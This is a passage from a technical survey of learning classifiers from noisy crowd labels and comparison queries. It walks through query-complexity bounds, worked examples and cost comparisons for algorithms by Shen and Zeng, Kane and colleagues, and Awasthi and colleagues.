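| 0.001 | 72,073 | 12.8 million | 1,479 | 6,014 |
| 0.0001 | 950,991 | 200 million | 1,780 | 8,467 |

The number of labels barely changes as the sample grows almost two-hundredfold, but the number of comparison answers per example more than doubles. BASELINE's labels per example rise more slowly, from 144 to 210. For the scheme to cost less than BASELINE, a comparison must therefore cost less than 3.7% of a label at ε = 0.01, and less than 2.5% at the stricter error target of ε = 0.0001. Shen and Zeng consider the growth in comparisons per example undesirable for large-scale learning, and by their definition the natural approach is label-saving but not query-efficient.

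Better sorting removes only one of the two logarithms. Gu and Xu's result is also a lower bound, so if the bad workers always lie, no method can fully sort n instances with fewer than about 10.5 · log₂ n answers per instance. Dropping the settled side avoids the full sort but still requires a reliable vote on every pair compared, and each vote takes a number of answers that grows with log n. To keep the number of comparisons per example constant, a learner must avoid both a full sort and reliable votes on most of the sample.

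## Keeping the number of comparisons per example constant

Compare-and-Label needs more comparisons per example as the sample grows because it sorts the whole sample and takes a reliable vote on every pair it compares. Shen and Zeng's main algorithm sorts only small sets. It keeps the three-phase plan of Awasthi and colleagues, in which a majority vote of three rough classifiers, each with error √ε/2, reaches error ε. In each phase, Compare-and-Label replaces the majority votes on labels.

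In the running example, the first classifier h₁ needs 695 training instances instead of 4,905. Up to logarithmic factors, the size of such a training set grows as 1/√ε, while the baseline m(ε, δ) grows as 1/ε. Sorting the set still takes on the order of log² n answers per instance, but the set's size as a fraction of m(ε, δ) approaches zero as ε does.

Screening is harder because the learner has to check about m(ε, δ) instances to find enough of h₁'s mistakes, so it can use only a constant number of comparisons on each. The label-only FILTER would use about 12,000 labels here. That number grows in proportion to the sample, so the labelling overhead would no longer tend to zero. The learner can often infer an instance's label by comparing it with an instance whose label is known, but it cannot infer labels from comparisons alone.

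### Two reference instances

The learner draws a screening sample S, picks a random subsample U from it, and uses Compare-and-Label to sort and label U. It then takes the highest-ranked negative instance in U, written x⁻, and the lowest-ranked positive one, x⁺. Any instance that scores below x⁻ must be negative, and any that scores above x⁺ must be positive. Only the instances in the gap between them remain uncertain.

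The eight patients from the earlier example show how this works. Suppose U consists of D, B and A, shown in brackets, and h₁ is wrong about F and G. A plus sign means that the patient needs intensive care.

```
patient         H    (D)    F    (B)    C     G    (A)    E
true label      -     -     -     -     -     +     +     +
label by h₁     -     -     +     -     -     -     +     +
                                  x⁻   <- gap ->    x⁺
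```

B is x⁻ and A is x⁺. Patient H is less ill than B, so H is negative. This matches h₁, so the learner drops H. Patient E is more ill than A, so E is positive. This also matches h₁, and the learner drops E. F is less ill than B, but h₁ labels F positive, so the learner keeps F as a mistake. C and G lie in the gap between B and A. The learner sorts and labels them separately, finds that G is positive, and adds G to the mistakes.

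### Asking a few workers at a time

Real workers may be wrong, so the filter asks several of them about each instance x outside U:

1. A randomly chosen worker compares x with x⁻. If the worker places x below x⁻, the learner also records x as below x⁺ without asking. Otherwise, the same worker compares x with x⁺.
2. After each odd number of workers, the learner checks the majority so far. It drops x if the majority places x below x⁻ and h₁ says negative, or if the majority places x above x⁺ and h₁ says positive.
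3. If this has not happened after N workers, the learner looks at the final majorities. If they place x in the gap, it sets x aside. If not, it keeps x as a suspected mistake.
4. Once it has gone through the sample, the learner runs Compare-and-Label on the instances it set aside. It adds those that h₁ got wrong to the suspected mistakes, along with any that h₁ got wrong in U.

The limit N is ln(1/ε)/(β − ½)², or 115 workers when ε = 0.01 and 70% of workers are perfect on comparisons. The random-walk argument for the label-only FILTER also applies here. If x is outside the gap and h₁ classifies it correctly, the filter needs 2.5 workers on average. If h₁ misclassifies x, the filter keeps it with probability at least 4/7.

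Each worker may answer two questions, so 2.5 workers may make up to five comparisons. An instance below x⁻ takes about 3.25 comparisons on average, because a worker who places it there skips the second question. In their proof, Shen and Zeng count the 2.5 workers as 2.5 comparisons, but this affects only the constant.

If h₁ labels an instance in the gap negative, the learner can also drop it early, as soon as a majority wrongly places it below x⁻. This can happen with probability up to 3/7, so the filter may also lose some of h₁'s mistakes in the gap, but no larger a share than elsewhere.

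### How small the gap must be

If the gap held a fixed fraction of the sample, such as 10%, the number of comparisons per example would grow as ε falls. The learner could still check the other 90% with few comparisons, but instances in the gap usually use all N workers, and N grows as ε falls. At two questions per worker, a 10% gap would add 23 comparisons per example at ε = 0.01 and 46 at ε = 0.0001. The learner would then have to sort a tenth of the sample, which would bring back the log² n factor.

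Shen and Zeng therefore limit the gap to √ε/4 of the sample, or 2.5% at ε = 0.01. With this limit, the same questions add at most 5.8 comparisons per example at ε = 0.01 and 1.2 at ε = 0.0001. The set left to sort is also small enough, at most 123 instances in the running example.

A larger subsample U makes the gap narrower, because its members lie closer together in the ranking. Shen and Zeng set

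|U| = (4/√ε) · ln(16/δ₁) + (24/δ₁)^(1/1000),

where δ₁ is the failure probability allotted to the filter, here δ/12. The last term is about 1, and the total is about 331 instances. The gap then contains about 28 other instances on average, well below the limit. A much larger U would be wasteful because the learner has to sort it.

Their proof bounds the probability of exceeding the limit by 2e^(−g|U|), where g = √ε/4, which is about 0.05% here. The proof omits a combinatorial factor, and the correct probability is about (1 + g|U|) · e^(−g|U|), or 0.2%. Increasing U to 400 instances would restore the stated bound.

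The published algorithm also doesn't cover the case where U contains no positive instances, which is likely if positives are very rare. The learner could then treat everything above x⁻ as the gap, which would still be small with high probability.

### Making the first classifier worse on purpose

Phase 2 needs instances that h₁ misclassifies, and the more accurate h₁ is, the more draws it takes to find enough of them. If h₁ errs on 0.1% of instances instead of 5%, the learner needs about 350,000 draws instead of 7,000.

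The learner cannot stop and return h₁ whenever it is already good enough, because it has no true labels with which to check. Shen and Zeng point out that measuring an error rate takes a number of correctly labelled instances roughly inversely proportional to that rate. They say this is as many as the method that sorts everything would need when the error is near ε. Their claim ignores the VC dimension d. At ε = 0.01, a few hundred instances might be enough for a rough check, compared with 4,905 for training. The number needed for a check still grows in proportion to 1/ε, though, and sorting that many instances would make the number of comparisons per example rise again.

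Their solution, Anti-Anti-Concentrate, takes no questions at all. Like Schapire's original method, it reverses some of h₁'s predictions at random, each with a small probability 1 − λ. With p = √ε/2 as the target error, λ satisfies

(1 − λ)(1 − p/2) = p/2.

For ε = 0.01, the learner reverses about 2.6% of h₁'s predictions. Even a perfect h₁ then errs about 2.6% of the time, so finding 350 mistakes takes at most about 13,700 draws on average. The other two classifiers can correct these artificial errors in the final vote.

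Shen and Zeng state that the error after this step is between √ε/6 and √ε/2, but the upper limit is wrong. A classifier that already errs 5% of the time would err 7.3% of the time after the reversals. The mistake is in a step of the proof that requires λ to be at most ½, but λ is about 0.97. If the other two classifiers err 5% of the time on their own distributions, the final vote could be wrong on 1.06% of instances, just over the 1% target.

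The learner can fix this by first training h₁ to an error of √ε/3, so that the reversals leave it within the stated range. This takes 1,164 training instances instead of 695 but does not change how the costs grow.

### The guarantee

Theorem 7 of Shen and Zeng assumes that β exceeds ½ by at least some constant. The algorithm then meets the PAC guarantee in polynomial time with

m_L = Õ( log((d + 1/δ)/ε) ) / (α − ½)²

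m_C = Õ( (d + (1/δ)^(1/1000)) / ε ),

where Õ hides further logarithmic factors. The number of labels still grows only slightly faster than log(d/ε), so the labelling overhead tends to zero. For fixed δ, the comparison overhead is

O( √ε · log²(d/ε) + 1 ).

The first term comes from sorting the small sets, and the 1 comes from screening. Shen and Zeng observe that the whole expression is bounded by a constant once ε ≤ (log d)^−4, because √ε · log² d is then at most 1. They call this a mild condition, since d is fixed for a given problem while ε can be as small as the user likes. How mild it is depends on d:

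| VC dimension d | Largest ε that meets the condition | m(ε, δ) at that ε |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.036 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.00044 | 18 million |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000027 | 380 billion |

The running example meets the condition easily. But with a million dimensions, the condition holds only if the learner aims for better than 99.997% accuracy, which would require 380 billion examples even without noise.

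If the condition is not met, the PAC guarantee still holds and only the overhead increases. For d = 1,000,000 and ε = 0.01, the first term in the overhead is about 34 before constants, compared with at most about 6 when the condition is met.

### What the constant hides

At ε = 0.01, the main algorithm uses about 9.5 million comparisons, half as many as sorting the whole sample. It uses about 5,300 labels instead of 1,092, because it runs five separate binary searches and allows each a smaller failure probability. These figures use the set sizes from the earlier calculation for the label-only algorithm, the published numbers of votes, and the average number of comparisons that Quicksort makes.

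| Target error ε | Comparisons per example, sorting everything | Comparisons per example, main algorithm | Labels, main algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3,836 | 1,940 | 5,300 |
| 0.001 | 6,014 | 750 | 6,700 |
| 0.0001 | 8,467 | 290 | 7,800 |
| 0.000001 | 14,200 | 44 | 10,400 |

As the target error rate gets lower, the main algorithm needs fewer comparisons per example, while the other method needs more. The main algorithm's number approaches a limit of at most five, but it is still far above that limit at one error in a million. At ε = 0.01, screening accounts for only about 1% of the comparisons, and nearly all the rest are used to sort the small sets.

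Shen and Zeng describe the total number of queries as comparable to that of the label-only algorithm, which is true of the growth rates. In the running example, however, the comparison version needs 9.5 million queries, 23 times the label-only algorithm's 420,000. It is therefore cheaper only if a comparison costs less than about 4.4% as much as a label.

The learner could sort less here too, because it needs only the labels in each small set and the two reference instances in U. After each pivot, it can drop the side whose labels are settled, and it can stop each vote early. With these changes, the main algorithm needs about 580,000 comparisons at ε = 0.01, while applying the same method to the whole sample takes 706,000. Most of the improvement at this accuracy comes from avoiding unnecessary sorting and voting. The filter helps more at stricter targets, reducing the number of comparisons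 per example from about 195 to 18 at ε = 0.0001.

### When reliable workers are a minority on both questions

The algorithm so far fails if most workers are wrong about either labels or comparisons. Zeng and Shen extend it to crowds in which reliable workers are a minority on both. As before, reliable workers err with probability at most η on any question. They make up a fraction α of the label pool and a fraction β of the comparison pool. The condition on η is the same as in their label-only version, except that it now applies to both groups:

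η < min(α, β)/16.

This requirement is hard to meet for comparisons because any method that sorts a list correctly must compare each instance with its immediate neighbours, so the limit applies even to pairs that are almost indistinguishable. With β = 0.2, reliable workers must be wrong less than 1.25% of the time on those pairs.

The learner prunes the two pools of workers separately, using the same rule as before. While sorting, it estimates the size of the majority for every pair it compares, and if the crowd is too divided, it asks the expert which instance has the higher score. It applies the same rule to labels during binary search. After pruning either pool, it restarts the whole algorithm.

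The published sorting procedure collects too few votes per pair. The proof requires estimating the majority size to within (1 − η)β/8, which takes about 64 times as many votes. The binary search procedure has the right constant. With the error corrected, sorting needs many more votes, but the number still grows at the same rate.

### The Test stage

As in the label-only version, pruning doesn't protect the filter, which queries too few workers about each instance. The label-only algorithm handles this with Phase 0, which checks crowd labels before training starts. The comparison version can't start with the same check, because the questions involve x⁻ and x⁺, which the learner doesn't have until it has sorted the subsample.

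Zeng and Shen therefore put a new stage, Test, inside the filter. It runs once for each reference instance. With δ₂ as the failure probability allotted to one run, the learner draws

(4/ε) · ln(8/δ₂)

new instances and asks a large group of workers to compare each one with the reference instance. If the workers are too evenly split on any of these comparisons, the learner asks the expert, prunes the comparison pool and restarts.

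If both runs finish without a restart, then with high probability no more than ε/4 of D consists of instances on which workers split badly, meaning those with a majority size of at most 1 − β/2 against either reference. The filter may handle these instances wrongly, but the robust super-sampling argument from the label-only version allows for them when the learner trains h₂.

Test adds only a bounded amount to the overhead, even though it takes a reliable vote on every instance it draws. For fixed β and δ, it collects on the order of log(1/ε) votes on each of about 1/ε instances. The overhead is measured relative to m(ε, δ), which also grows as (1/ε) · log(1/ε), so the ratio stays bounded. After Test finishes, the filter can screen the main sample with only a few workers per instance.

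But the constants are very large. With α = β = 0.2, η = 0.01 and the usual ε and δ, each run of Test draws about 5,530 instances and asks about 19,450 workers to compare each one with the reference. The two runs take 215 million comparisons. With the corrected number of votes for sorting, one full pass of the algorithm takes roughly a billion comparisons, and the learner may have to restart many times.

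The 2023 algorithm also leaves out the Anti-Anti-Concentrate step, although its filter still assumes that h₁'s error is at least √ε/6. Restoring this step would require no extra queries.

### Theorem 18

Theorem 18 of Zeng and Shen, which is Theorem 11 in the conference version, gives the PAC guarantee in polynomial time. Its query counts use the quantity T(α, η) from their label-only result, which reflects how many expert answers pruning needs. Write T_α for T(α, η) and T_β for T(β, η). For fixed δ in the second line, the counts are

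m_L = T_α² · (T_α + T_β) · Õ( log((d + (T_α + T_β)/δ)/ε) )

m_C = T_β² · Õ( (T_α + T_β)^(1001/1000) · d/ε )

m_V = T_α + T_β.

The sum T_α + T_β appears in both crowd counts because a restart repeats all the work. If workers fail a comparison test, the learner has to collect its labels again too. The exponent 1001/1000 combines one factor for the restarts with the small power of 1/δ in the sample-size formula for Quicksort. An appendix gives a version of the theorem with 1/α² and 1/β² in place of T_α² and T_β².

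For constant α and β, the labelling overhead tends to zero and the number of expert answers is bounded. The comparison overhead is also bounded once ε is below (log d)^−4. The main text gives m_V as an exact sum, but the proof establishes it only up to a constant factor. With α = β = 0.2 and η = 0.01, the sum is 8.2, but the update rule allows up to 40 restarts for each pool, so the learner may need as many as 80 expert answers.

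### The four results side by side

The table compares the two label-only algorithms of Awasthi and colleagues with the two comparison algorithms. It gives the overheads for small ε, with α, β and δ fixed and constants and smaller logarithmic factors omitted.

| Algorithm | Workers assumed | m_L | m_C | m_V | Labelling overhead | Comparison overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only, no expert | Clear majority perfect | d/ε | 0 | 0 | Constant | 0 |
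| Labels only, with expert | Any fraction α > 0 perfect | d/ε | 0 | 1/α | Constant | 0 |
| Labels and comparisons, no expert | Clear majority perfect on each type of question | log(d/ε) | d/ε | 0 | Tends to 0 | Constant |
| Labels and comparisons, with expert | Any fractions α, β > 0 with error at most η < min(α, β)/16 | log(d/ε) | d/ε | T_α + T_β | Tends to 0 | Constant |

Comparisons reduce the number of labels from order d/ε to order log(d/ε), but the learner then needs on the order of d/ε comparisons.

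The table leaves out the load, which neither comparison paper bounds. Without an expert, the load can be as low as 2, because a worker in the filter may compare an instance with both references. With an expert, each new worker must first answer all the earlier test questions for that pool. In the example with α = β = 0.2, a new worker might have to answer 40 test comparisons before the learner could use a real one.

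## What no number of queries can buy

Comparison queries reduce the number of labels the learner needs, but the algorithms so far do not reduce the total number of queries. Whether a better algorithm could do so depends on the hypothesis class and the distribution of instances. More queries cannot correct the errors that every worker makes.

### When a few answers settle many labels

To reduce the total, a learner has to infer the labels of many instances from answers about a few. *Active classification with comparison queries* (Kane, Lovett and colleagues, 2017) measures how far this is possible using the inference dimension, the smallest k such that, in every set of k instances and for every possible true classifier, the label of at least one instance follows from the labels and comparisons of the others. The model assumes that all answers are correct.

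For the blood test, the inference dimension is 3. Of any three readings, at least two have the same label, and the label of the one farther from the cut-off follows from the label of the other. For example, if a reading is positive, every higher reading is positive too. Two readings are not enough because they may lie on opposite sides of the cut-off, and then neither label follows from the other.

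For half-planes, where a straight line divides the plane, the learner needs comparisons as well. Let q be the positive point closest to the line, and let p and r be two other positive points. Every point in the cone that starts at q and has edges through p and r can be written as q + a(p − q) + b(r − q), with a and b at least zero. Its score is

f(q) + a(f(p) − f(q)) + b(f(r) − f(q)),

which is at least f(q), so the point must be positive. Any seven points include four with the same label, and one of those four always lies in a cone formed by the other three. The inference dimension is therefore at most 7, and Kane and colleagues state that it is actually 5.

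The algorithm for half-planes works in rounds. It asks for the labels of 30 random points, then uses at most 30 comparisons to find the positive and the negative point closest to the line. It labels everything in the widest cone at each of these two points. Only six points determine the cones. Another random point falls outside them only if it would be one of the six that determine the cones for all 31 points, which has probability at most 6/31. Each round therefore labels on average at least 25/31, or about 81%, of the remaining points.

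A similar symmetry argument shows that, for any class with finite inference dimension k, a learner can label n instances with on the order of k log k · log n questions.

The table is for the half-plane algorithm run on a sample of m(ε, δ) points, with d = 3 and δ = 0.05. The last two columns assume that 70% of workers always answer both types of question correctly and that the learner takes a majority vote on each question.

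| Target error ε | Correct answers, labels only | Correct answers, labels and comparisons | Crowd answers, BASELINE | Crowd answers, labels and comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1,681 | 420 | 220,000 | 47,000 |
| 0.0001 | 306,000 | 600 | 60 million | 71,000 |

For half-planes, comparisons reduce the total number of queries as well as the number of labels, and both overheads tend to zero. Choosing which points to label would not achieve this without comparisons, because in the worst case a learner that can only ask for labels must label essentially every point in the plane.

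### Why three dimensions are different

The saving disappears for halfspaces in three dimensions, even if the boundary has to pass through the origin. Kane and colleagues prove this by constructing points whose labels give almost no information about one another. In a version with four points, point j has coordinates (10^j, j · 10^j, j² · 10^j), and five different halfspaces give the points these scores:

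| Score function | Point 1 | Point 2 | Point 3 | Point 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₀ | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| f₁ | −10 | 100 | 7,000 | 170,000 |
| f₂ | 10 | −100 | 1,000 | 70,000 |
| f₃ | 70 | 100 | −1,000 | 10,000 |
| f₄ | 170 | 700 | 1,000 | −10,000 |

Suppose f₀ is the true score, so all four points are positive. To rule out f₂, the learner must make a query that involves point 2, because f₀ and f₂ give the other three points the same labels and the same order. The same is true of each other point and its function. A label query involves one point and a comparison involves two, so the learner needs at least two queries about these four points to determine all their labels.

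The pattern continues for any number of points n, and the learner needs at least n/2 questions, so the inference dimension is infinite. Yet this class has VC dimension 3, the same as half-planes, so m(ε, δ) is the same for both. The VC dimension alone does not determine whether comparisons can reduce the total.

The same construction limits PAC learners. Let D be uniform over 1/ε such points, and let the true classifier label one randomly chosen point negative. Misclassifying one point then gives an error of ε. Kane and colleagues show that a learner that asks fewer than 1/(4ε) questions has an error of at least ε with probability at least 1/6. In general, the worst-case number of questions grows only logarithmically in 1/ε if the inference dimension is finite, and at least in proportion to 1/ε if it is infinite.

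A counting argument adds d to this bound. Some set of d instances can be labeled in 2^d ways, and each yes-or-no answer at most halves the number of possibilities. Together, the two arguments give the bound of order d + 1/ε that Shen and Zeng cite.

The bound describes how the number of questions grows but gives little information about its actual size. At ε = 0.01, the 1/(4ε) argument rules out only learners that ask fewer than 25 questions, while the formula for labels alone gives 1,681 even for d = 3.

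### When labels are noisy near the boundary

Xu and colleagues prove a different lower bound for a learner whose labels may be wrong and stay wrong when it asks again. Their Theorem 11 uses Tsybakov noise, in which labels may become almost random near the boundary. A parameter κ describes how severe this is, and κ = 1 corresponds to Massart noise. For some distributions, the number of labels and comparisons together must be at least of order

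(1/ε)^(2κ−2) · log(1/δ) + d log(1/ε).

The first term comes from placing the cut-off, which comparisons cannot help with. The second term carries over from a lower bound for active learning with labels alone.

With κ = 1, d = 10, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the expression is about 49, almost all of it from d log(1/ε). The same d log(1/ε) limit applies to an active learner that uses only labels, so comparisons do not improve the growth rate.

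For larger κ, comparisons do help. The lower bound with labels alone is of order d · (1/ε)^(2κ−2), which is 1,000 for κ = 1.5 if constants and logarithms are ignored. With comparisons, the product becomes a sum, d + (1/ε)^(2κ−2), which is 110. Xu and colleagues have algorithms that come within logarithmic factors of this sum for well-behaved distributions. The number falls because the learner uses its noisy labels only to place a cut-off on a line, which does not get harder as d grows.

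In the worst case, comparisons therefore mainly shift the cost from one type of question to another. They reduce the total only for particular classes, distributions or types of noise.

### Assumptions that restore the saving

The three-dimensional example needs coordinates that grow at least tenfold from one point to the next, which data stored with limited precision cannot sustain for long. Kane and colleagues show that if every instance has d whole-number coordinates between 0 and N, the inference dimension is at most 16d · log(4Nd).

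The proof uses the pigeonhole principle. When m instances with the same label are sorted by distance from the boundary, closest first, there are m−1 steps from one instance to the next, and 2^(m−1) possible combinations of those steps. Each combination adds up to a vector of whole numbers of limited size. For large m there are fewer such vectors than combinations, so two combinations must have the same sum. The learner can therefore reach one of the instances from the closest one using only earlier steps, none of which moves towards the boundary, so the label of that instance follows from the others.

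The largest reduction in questions comes when the instances are all combinations of yes-or-no features. With 30 features there are about a billion instances, and Kane and colleagues' bounds imply that about 1.7 million questions are enough to label all of them for any halfspace. However, the straightforward algorithm has to check whether each of the billion instances has a label that follows from the answers. Kane and colleagues leave open whether a learner can do this in time polynomial in the number of features.

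For ordinary data, the guarantee may be too weak to help. Suppose the running example has nine features stored as 32-bit whole numbers. The inference dimension is then at most about 840, and the bound on the number of questions is about a million, while 4,905 labels would be enough without comparisons. The bound falls below the label-only figure only when the target error is below about 0.006%. The true number of questions may be much smaller, but the theorem does not prove this.

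A margin also limits the inference dimension. If η is the smallest distance of any instance from the boundary divided by the largest, the inference dimension is at most 10d · log(d + 1) · log(2/η). Even if the closest instance is a million times closer than the farthest, log(2/η) is only about 21. The factor d is unavoidable, because Kane and colleagues construct n instances in n + 1 dimensions that all have a large margin but still require on the order of n questions.

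Another approach is to make an assumption about the distribution D instead of about every possible instance. *The Power of Comparisons for Actively Learning Linear Classifiers* (2019) introduces an average version of the inference dimension, a function g(n) that bounds the probability that no label in a random sample of n instances follows from answers about the other instances. For halfspaces in a fixed number of dimensions, and under weak conditions on D, g(n) is at most about 2^(−cn²), where the constant c depends on the number of dimensions.

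The square in the exponent is important. A sample of n instances has at most n^k subsets of size k. By the union bound, the probability that any of them lacks an instance whose label the learner can infer is at most

n^k · 2^(−ck²) = 2^(k log₂ n − ck²).

This is tiny once k is well above (log₂ n)/c. The inference dimension of the sample is then of order log n, even though the whole class has infinite inference dimension. A learner can therefore label the sample using a number of questions that grows as a power of log n. *Noise-tolerant, Reliable Active Classification with Comparison Queries* (2020) also uses the average version to get query-efficient algorithms for classes with infinite inference dimension.

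A crowd could answer these questions by majority vote, as in the half-plane example. The crowdsourcing algorithms do not use this because their guarantees cover every D, including distributions where comparisons cannot reduce the total.

### Other kinds of questions

People can also compare two possible labels for the same instance, such as two summaries of one text. *Active Learning with Label Comparisons* (Yona, Moran and colleagues, 2022) studies these comparisons for tasks with k classes. If a learner receives random instances, the comparisons may not help it any more than the correct label alone. Even when every instance comes with a complete ranking of all k classes, learning a linear classifier on a line can require on the order of k/ε instances.

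In the proof, each class has a centre on the line, and every instance belongs to the class with the nearest centre. The centres come in pairs, and each pair has a test point on top of one of its two centres. Moving both centres one step puts the other centre on the test point, which changes the correct label there. The rankings at all other test points should stay the same, so the learner can find the right label only by seeing that point. The published proof spaces the pairs evenly, so the move can change the ranking at a test point halfway between two pairs, but uneven spacing avoids this.

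The number of comparisons a learner needs depends on which ones it makes. It can find the best of k labels with k − 1 comparisons, by comparing the current winner with each remaining label in turn. But on a line, each class borders at most two others, so the learner needs to compare only neighbouring classes. With ten classes and ε = 0.01, a binary search for each of the nine boundaries takes about 90 comparisons in total. Finding the best of all ten labels at every step could take about 810. The learner can use the shorter method only if it knows which classes are neighbours.

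*PAC Learning with Query Feedback* (Hutton, Melrod and Shao, 2026) covers a broader range of questions. In each round, the learner receives one random instance, picks one allowed set of labels, and asks whether the instance's true label is in it. In the paper's example, the label is the species of bacteria causing an infection, and each available drug works against a known group of species. Trying a drug shows whether the species is in that drug's group.

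Their bounds depend on a query dimension D_Q, which reflects how hard it is to tell the possible labels apart with the allowed questions. An instance with eight possible labels contributes 7 to the dimension if the learner can test only one label at a time. If the learner can ask about any set of labels, it can halve the possibilities with each question, and the contribution falls to 3. For a class that can assign any of the eight labels to each of ten instances, D_Q is 70 in the first case and 30 in the second.

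The main theorem states that the number of rounds needed is at least of order

(D_Q + log(1/δ)) / ε

and at most of order D_Q²/ε, up to logarithmic factors. If the allowed questions can always split the remaining labels into two groups of similar size, the upper bound improves to D_Q/ε, which matches the lower bound up to logarithms.

Better questions reduce D_Q but do not remove the factor 1/ε. In the lower-bound example, a single instance has probability 1 − 8ε and reveals nothing useful. At ε = 0.01, the learner sees a useful instance in only 8% of rounds. A crowdsourcing learner may search a large unlabelled sample before asking anything, so it could skip the uninformative instances without using any queries. The theorem therefore gives no lower bound on the number of questions that learner needs. It also does not cover wrong answers or comparisons between instances.

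### When all workers make the same mistake

All the limits so far concern how many questions a learner needs to reach a given accuracy. If the whole crowd shares a mistake, the learner cannot reach some levels of accuracy however many questions it asks. Awasthi and colleagues give the extreme case, in which all workers label according to a single wrong function, so a second worker always gives the same label as the first.

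Suppose all workers are wrong about the same 5% of instances, and two classifiers in the hypothesis class disagree on 10% of D. If the workers agree with one classifier on half of that region and with the other on the rest, either classifier could be the true one, since the workers would be wrong about 5% of instances in both cases. The learner's classifier must differ from at least one of the two on at least 5% of D, so no algorithm can guarantee an error below 5%, even with unlimited queries and computing time.

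With unlimited computing time, the learner could choose the classifier in the class whose labels most often match the workers' answers. It would differ from those answers on at most 5% of instances, and so from the true labels on at most 10%. But finding that classifier is the agnostic learning problem, which is computationally hard for halfspaces. Shen and Zeng leave agnostic learning from crowds to future work.

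If the workers' answers follow a wrong function that belongs to the hypothesis class, the learner has no computational difficulty, but nothing in the answers reveals the error. For example, hospital staff might all rank patients correctly but send too many to intensive care. A halfspace with a shifted boundary would fit their answers perfectly. Because the comparisons are still right, the crowd could sort the 4,905 patients, and a trusted expert could then correct this particular mistake by labeling at most 13 of them.

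Massart workers, who all make mistakes, can replace perfect ones, as shown earlier, because their errors are independent and a majority vote can correct them. A majority vote can't correct errors that all workers share. If five workers each have an independent 5% chance of being wrong on every instance, their majority is wrong only about 0.12% of the time. If all five are wrong about the same 5% of instances, the majority is still wrong 5% of the time, even though each worker is 95% accurate in both cases.

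Voting can work even if each person always repeats the same mistakes, as long as different people make different mistakes. A randomly chosen worker still only has to be right with probability clearly above ½ on every instance, and a crowd of Massart workers meets this condition by definition.

Shen and Zeng point out that some earlier crowdsourcing methods guarantee only that the labelling error, averaged over instances, tends to zero as the sample grows. That still allows √n of the n labels to be wrong. In a sample of 4,905, about 70 labels could be wrong, which could make a learner that assumes every label is correct fail.

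### Finding the good workers

Even if no worker is perfect, a learner may still find the most accurate ones. Awasthi and colleagues show how to do this without an expert when more than half of the workers are each wrong on at most a fraction ε of instances and the rest are each wrong on at least 4ε.

Good workers are wrong on at most ε of instances and bad workers on at least 4ε, or 1% and 4% when ε = 1%. Two good workers disagree on at most 2ε of instances, because at least one of them must be wrong whenever they disagree. A good worker and a bad one disagree on at least 4ε − ε = 3ε. The learner estimates the disagreement between two workers to within ε/2 and treats them as similar if the estimate is below 2.5ε, which is 2.5% in this example.

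The algorithm represents workers as points in a graph and links similar ones. It tests about 11n random pairs among n workers, which is enough to link at least half of the good workers into one large group with high probability. It then compares each remaining worker with one member of each large group. No link joins a good worker to a bad one, so the good workers end up in a group of their own, which is the largest because they are the majority.

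The expected number of questions per worker is of order (1/ε) · log(n/δ). For 100 workers, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, standard bounds require about 24,000 instances for each test. Each worker takes part in about 22 of the random tests, and so gives around 530,000 answers if every test uses new instances.

Giving every worker the same instances requires far fewer answers. About 27,600 instances are enough to compare all 4,950 pairs of workers, and the learner no longer needs the random pairing. The good workers are then those who are similar to more than half of the pool, counting themselves. Each person still answers more than five times as many questions as the noise-free training set has examples, so this method suits a small group of long-term annotators better than a crowdsourcing platform.

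The learner needs more instances to tell good workers from bad ones when their error rates are closer together. If bad workers could have an error of 3.2ε instead of 4ε, their disagreement with good workers could be as low as 2.2ε. The learner would then have to estimate disagreement to within 0.1ε, which takes about 25 times as many instances. At 3ε or below, a bad worker may disagree with a good one no more than two good workers disagree with each other, and the test no longer separates them.

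Even after an algorithm finds the good workers, learning a halfspace from their labels can be as hard as agnostic learning, because the labels still contain errors. A majority vote among these workers could be less accurate than any one of them. If each mislabels 1% of instances, at least half of them can be wrong together on as much as 2%.

The method also assumes that most workers are good, which we cannot confirm from their answers. If every worker answered according to the same function, and that function had an error of 10%, they would never disagree, and the algorithm would classify them all as good.

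## What a query costs when people answer it

A query count becomes a budget once each kind of question has a price. Let c_L, c_C and c_V be the prices of a label query, a comparison query and a verified query. The learner also has to pay for its workforce. If recruiting and instructing one person costs s, a fraction r of recruits pass the screening, and the learner uses answers from W workers, then

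total = c_L · m_L + c_C · m_C + c_V · m_V + s · W/r.

*The Importance of Being Expert* (Anagnostopoulos, Becchetti and colleagues, 2015) uses a shorter version with one price for ordinary workers and a much higher one for experts.

### The price at which comparisons pay

Suppose one learner needs m_L labels, and another needs m_L′ labels and m_C comparisons. The second is cheaper if

c_C / c_L < (m_L − m_L′) / m_C.

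This is why the limits calculated earlier for d = 10, ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and 70% perfect workers were roughly 4%. A stricter error target barely changes them. With Shen and Zeng's main algorithm, a comparison must cost less than about 4% as much as a label at ε = 0.001 and 0.0001, and less than 8% as much at ε = 0.000001. As the error target approaches zero, about 2.5 labels per example are weighed against at most five comparisons, so a comparison could cost half as much as a label, but no practical target comes near that point.

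Accuracy matters more, because the number of votes per comparison is proportional to 1/(β − ½)². If 80% of workers were right about comparisons instead of 70%, Compare-and-Label would need 4/9 as many answers, and its limit would rise from 3.7% to 8.4%. The best case is a learner that drops the settled side after each pivot and stops each vote early. If 95% of comparisons but only 70% of labels are right, this learner needs about 92,000 comparisons, while BASELINE needs 172,000 labels, so a comparison can cost almost twice as much as a label before BASELINE becomes cheaper. Comparisons are worth buying if people are much better at comparing than at labelling, even if comparing is no faster.

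### Measurements of time and error

In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) ran seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing platform, with 100 people in each. They randomly assigned each person either to give a number for every item, such as the age of someone in a photograph, or to say which of two items had the higher number. They turned the numbers into comparisons so that they could count errors the same way for both groups.

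People who compared made fewer errors in all seven experiments and finished sooner. But the times are for the whole task, and the comparison version had half as many questions, because each question used up two items. The response counts in *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) imply this for six of the experiments. Dividing the median times by the number of questions gives a less favourable picture:

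| Task | Errors, comparing | Errors, rating | Seconds per comparison | Seconds per rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 36 | 66 |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 10.5 | 19 |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 6.2 | 7.0 |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 13 | 13 |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 10.5 | 9.3 |
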